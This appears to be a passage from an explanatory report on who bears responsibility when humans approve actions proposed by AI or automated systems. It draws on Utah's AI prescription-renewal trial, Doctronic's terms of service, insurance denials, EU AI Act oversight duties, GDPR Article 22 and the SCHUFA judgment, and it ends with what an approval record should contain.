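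Changing an order form can prevent errors that people would otherwise have to catch. In a case on AHRQ PSNet, the ordering software's default frequency for phenytoin was three times a day. A busy resident left it unchanged and overrode the alert, the hospital pharmacy missed the error or overrode its own alert, and the community pharmacy didn't question it. The patient had temporary symptoms of poisoning. The hospital then changed the default to once a day, which protects the next patient even if the resident and both pharmacies make the same mistakes again. An AI that fills in order forms needs similar care, and the software could show the result as a number of tablets before anyone approves it, because people are much less likely to accept "38½ tablets" than "160".

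The software should also show current test results. In HealthTrust's *Epoetin and Darbepoetin Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a doctor who orders a drug for anaemia sees the patient's latest blood pressure, haemoglobin and iron results, and the software checks whether the hospital measured the haemoglobin within the last seven days. The override study suggests that the software should handle kidney results the same way, since doctors were almost always wrong to dismiss kidney alerts.

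A rule that only compares test results with a limit can't catch a missing test. To catch one, the rule must also hold the renewal when the last kidney test is, say, more than a year old. Utah has proposed this for a few drugs. The system could allow a short supply while the patient arranges the test, as long as stopping the drug is riskier than continuing it for a few weeks.

Deciding which alerts to keep is harder than recommending fewer, more specific ones. Hospitals can start with the types that doctors almost always override for good reasons, such as duplicate drug alerts, and check what happens to patients after the overrides. AHRQ PSNet describes investigators who searched records for antibiotic overdoses that followed an overridden alert. Many of these overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms. The investigators used the results to remove useless alerts and identify the ones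 they had to keep.

An AI doesn't get tired of alerts, so it could consider all 48 per admission with the same care, but it would still have to decide which ones to escalate. If it escalated every alert, a clinician would face the same 44 useless warnings as before. If it dismissed alerts itself, the pharmacist would need to know, because otherwise an order whose overdose alert had been dismissed would look the same as one that never triggered an overdose alert. Showing dismissed alerts to the next person in the chain is easy, and it would have given the San Francisco nurse a good reason to interrupt the head nurse.

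## Who is responsible for an approved action

The person who approves a harmful action isn't always legally responsible for it. Depending on who they are and what duties they already had, their approval can leave a customer with the loss, expose a professional to discipline, or make no difference.

### Trades, denials and prescriptions

A trading firm is responsible to its regulators for the orders it sends, whatever produced them. Knight Capital paid for a technician's mistake and Citigroup for a trader's, because the firm has a duty to control its orders and an employee's approval doesn't transfer that duty. A retail customer's approval has more effect. All five platforms that Finder compared hold the customer responsible for investment losses, and someone who has tapped "confirm" will struggle to argue that the order was unauthorized. Approving a strategy in advance probably works the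 same way, though it leaves more room to dispute what the strategy covered. The customer could still have a claim if the broker sent a larger order than the confirmation screen showed.

An insurer's main duty comes from its contract. If a policy covers a knee operation, the insurer must pay for it whether a physician or a program denied the claim. A physician's signature may satisfy a law that requires clinical review, but it doesn't change what the policy covers. Signing can also make the physician answerable to a medical board. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state's medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director because his refusal to authorize a gallbladder operation was a medical decision.

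An insurer can owe much less than the harm that follows from its refusal to pay. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), a man's employer health plan refused to pay for the arthritis drug his doctor had prescribed, and he had a severe reaction to a substitute. The US Supreme Court held that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, displaced his state-law claim for damages. Patients in such plans can generally recover the refused benefit but not compensation for the injury.

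The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Stanford professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, and that courts haven't worked this out "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". JD Supra's legal commentary *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also describes the rules as unsettled, and suggests that the malpractice cover in Utah's trial may influence how regulators and courts later divide responsibility.

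### Utah's named prescribers

Every prescription renewed by AI in Utah carries a licensed physician's name. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, a physician approves each renewal "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. The approval is direct in phase one, but in later phases it may consist only of having set the rules, much as a brokerage customer approves a trading strategy. Each group of drugs now leaves phase one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a page for patients, already says that a physician doesn't need to approve each renewal, although in October 2026 one still did.

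The licensing division's promise not to act against physicians who lend only their names binds only the division. Under the agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic, injured patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have, and Doctronic must protect the office and the division from claims arising from its work. The Utah Department of Commerce says a similar agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, also waives no remedies.

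Suppose in phase three the AI renews metformin for the man whose kidneys have started to fail, and the drug injures him. The division would take no action against the named physician, but the man could sue the physician, Doctronic or both. The physician might argue that nothing in the AI's record suggested kidney trouble. The man's lawyer could reply that whoever set a metformin protocol that didn't require a blood test result had chosen not to find out. No court seems to have decided between these arguments.

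The promise covers only physicians who don't deal directly with a patient or another healthcare provider. This creates an odd incentive, because a named prescriber who never looks at a case is protected, but one who phones the patient about a doubtful answer could in principle face discipline. The office also says in its published answers that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce some of them. Holland & Knight reports that Utah has granted similar relief in its newer healthcare trials.

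### What Doctronic changed in its terms

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* pointed out in March 2026 that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy discussed the problem in its May memorandum. At the time, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of the patient's fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would have exceeded $200 only for a patient with more than 50 renewals in six months.

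The office worried that a company could use such clauses in court to limit the duty of care the state expected of it. It asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and stop applying the cap.

Doctronic has largely complied. By November 2026, its *Terms of Service* no longer contained the malpractice clause. They now establish a physician–patient relationship, and each renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine by that physician", whether or not the physician reviewed it. The $200 cap no longer applies to Utah renewals.

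Doctronic still caps its total liability for renewals, though probably at a much higher amount. The cap is now set by the limits of the relevant insurance that it or its affiliated medical practices hold, but the clause gives no figure. Suppose the policy pays at most $3 million and a software fault injures 20 patients, causing $500,000 of harm to each. If the cap covers all their claims together, they would share $3 million for $10 million of harm. Patients can't estimate this risk without knowing the policy's limits. Utah also lets companies insure themselves, and a cap tied to an insurance policy would then have no obvious amount. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI.

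As written, the cap limits what Doctronic owes and doesn't mention the named physician, so the physician could face a claim for any amount above it. The terms still exclude indirect, consequential and punitive damages where the law allows, apparently for renewals too.

Patients agree to individual arbitration unless they opt out by letter within 30 days, although small claims can still go to court. Arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent, so courts may get few chances to answer Mello's question. Patients may also have to cover Doctronic's costs if a claim results from knowingly false or incomplete answers, or from a material breach of the terms. The woman who forgot to mention her ibuprofen didn't knowingly give an incomplete answer, but the terms also forbid giving "incorrect information", so the company could try to argue that she breached them.

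The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective system won't have to prove negligence, and the company selling it can't use a contract to exclude or cap what it owes them under the directive.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. That person then protects the system and its owners, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, even though a valve had stuck open and a light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close.

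Utah's named prescribers could be responsible for renewals they never reviewed. If physicians review only 10% of renewals in phase three, they will never see about nine in ten of the serious errors. Under Doctronic's terms, the unreviewed renewals are still the named physician's practice of medicine. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that prescriptions from Nolla's AI will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them.

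Patients also have reason to worry about approvers being blamed, because a company that can settle a complaint that way has less reason to fix the screen that misled the approver. Citigroup could have dismissed its trader without changing the field that showed −58,000,000, and the next trader would have seen the same number.

The usual argument for naming a responsible person is that otherwise nobody is accountable. Utah's office makes this argument when it says its approach puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Without a name, Doctronic could blame the physicians' protocol, the physicians could blame the software, and the patient might have to sue without knowing whose decision caused the injury. A physician with a licence at stake may also refuse to put their name to a dangerous protocol. This is a good argument for naming someone, but it fits Utah's agreement badly, because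 the agreement removes much of the licence risk for the physicians who do the least. They could still be sued, though insurance may cover most of the cost.

It seems fairer to hold people responsible for what they could control. The physician who wrote the protocol can answer for its drugs and questions, and a reviewer for the cases they reviewed. The company should answer if its software misreads a dose. Patients could still pursue a named person or company. Nolla's trial adds a safeguard, because a physician chosen by the state's medical board will oversee the reviews and may be freer to object than one the company picked. However, it is only fair to hold a physician responsible for the system if they have the power to stop it.

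### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives overseers such a power, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
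- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A care coordinator whose manager penalizes every departure from the software's estimate arguably lacks that authority.

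Neither article requires a person to approve each action or to catch a minimum share of errors. Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Flawed advice lowered the scores of the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had been trained on AI.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists individually, and the second to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need a safety assessment.

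| Use | High-risk under the Act? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Placing trades | Not listed | – |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding claims under private insurance | Not listed by name | – |
| Deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for healthcare services | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Prescribing or renewing drugs | Yes, if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

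Software that sets the price of a private health policy is high-risk, but software that refuses a claim under that policy may not be. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to many refused claims. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data. A firm's own trades will rarely fall under Article 22, because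 they aren't decisions about a person.

Germany has used the option to authorize some decisions by law. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide claims automatically when they grant the customer's request. Like most of the US state laws on health insurance, it treats automatic approval more leniently than automatic refusal.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it much harder for an insurer to argue that an employee's click takes a refusal outside Article 22 because the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Someone whom a lender had refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA declined to give details and argued that it only supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every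 time.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

Article 22 therefore probably still applies to a decision that a person has only formally signed off. The EU's data protection authorities had already advised that a decision is still solely automated when someone routinely applies the result without any real influence on it. If a European insurer's physician read only the software's two lines and signed the knee denial, the patient could argue that the software had made the decision. If another company supplied the software, that company might have duties to the patient too.

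The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance on the software is too much. A court couldn't decide that from how often a physician agrees with the software, just as an acceptance rate doesn't show whether an approver is checking. The court would need to know what the physician read.

### What a record of an approval should hold

AWS's list of what to record includes who approved an action and when, but not what the approver saw, which someone would also need to reconstruct the approval.

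| Item | What to keep | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The exact drug and dose, payment or order | Whether the agent made the error |
| Evidence shown | The screen as the approver saw it, including missing data and hidden warnings | Whether a careful approver could have caught the error |
| Model version | The model, its instructions and the rules in force | Whether an update introduced the error |
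| Approver | Name, role, and whether they approved this case or only a standing rule | Who decided, and with what authority |
| Time spent | When they opened and closed the case, and which documents they viewed | Whether they could have reviewed it properly |
| Action executed | The exact action that took effect | Whether it matched what they approved |

Of the items to record, the evidence shown to the approver is probably the easiest to neglect. A log stating only that Citigroup's trader overrode the warnings would omit that most of them were out of sight. The firm also has to keep the model's original output. Recording only the model version isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may have withdrawn it before a dispute begins.

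Doctronic's monthly reports to Utah include the numbers of renewals accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The state can use these reports to supervise the trial, but they won't normally show what happened to a particular patient. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule requiring providers to create a medical record and make it available to each patient. Doctronic may well keep detailed records anyway, but an injured patient would have to get them from the company they might be suing.

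Under the AI Act, organizations must keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months. That is a short time when a drug damages the kidneys slowly, since patients often have years to bring a claim. Approvers should also be able to get a copy of the record. A physician accused of missing a bad blood test could then show that the result never appeared on the screen.
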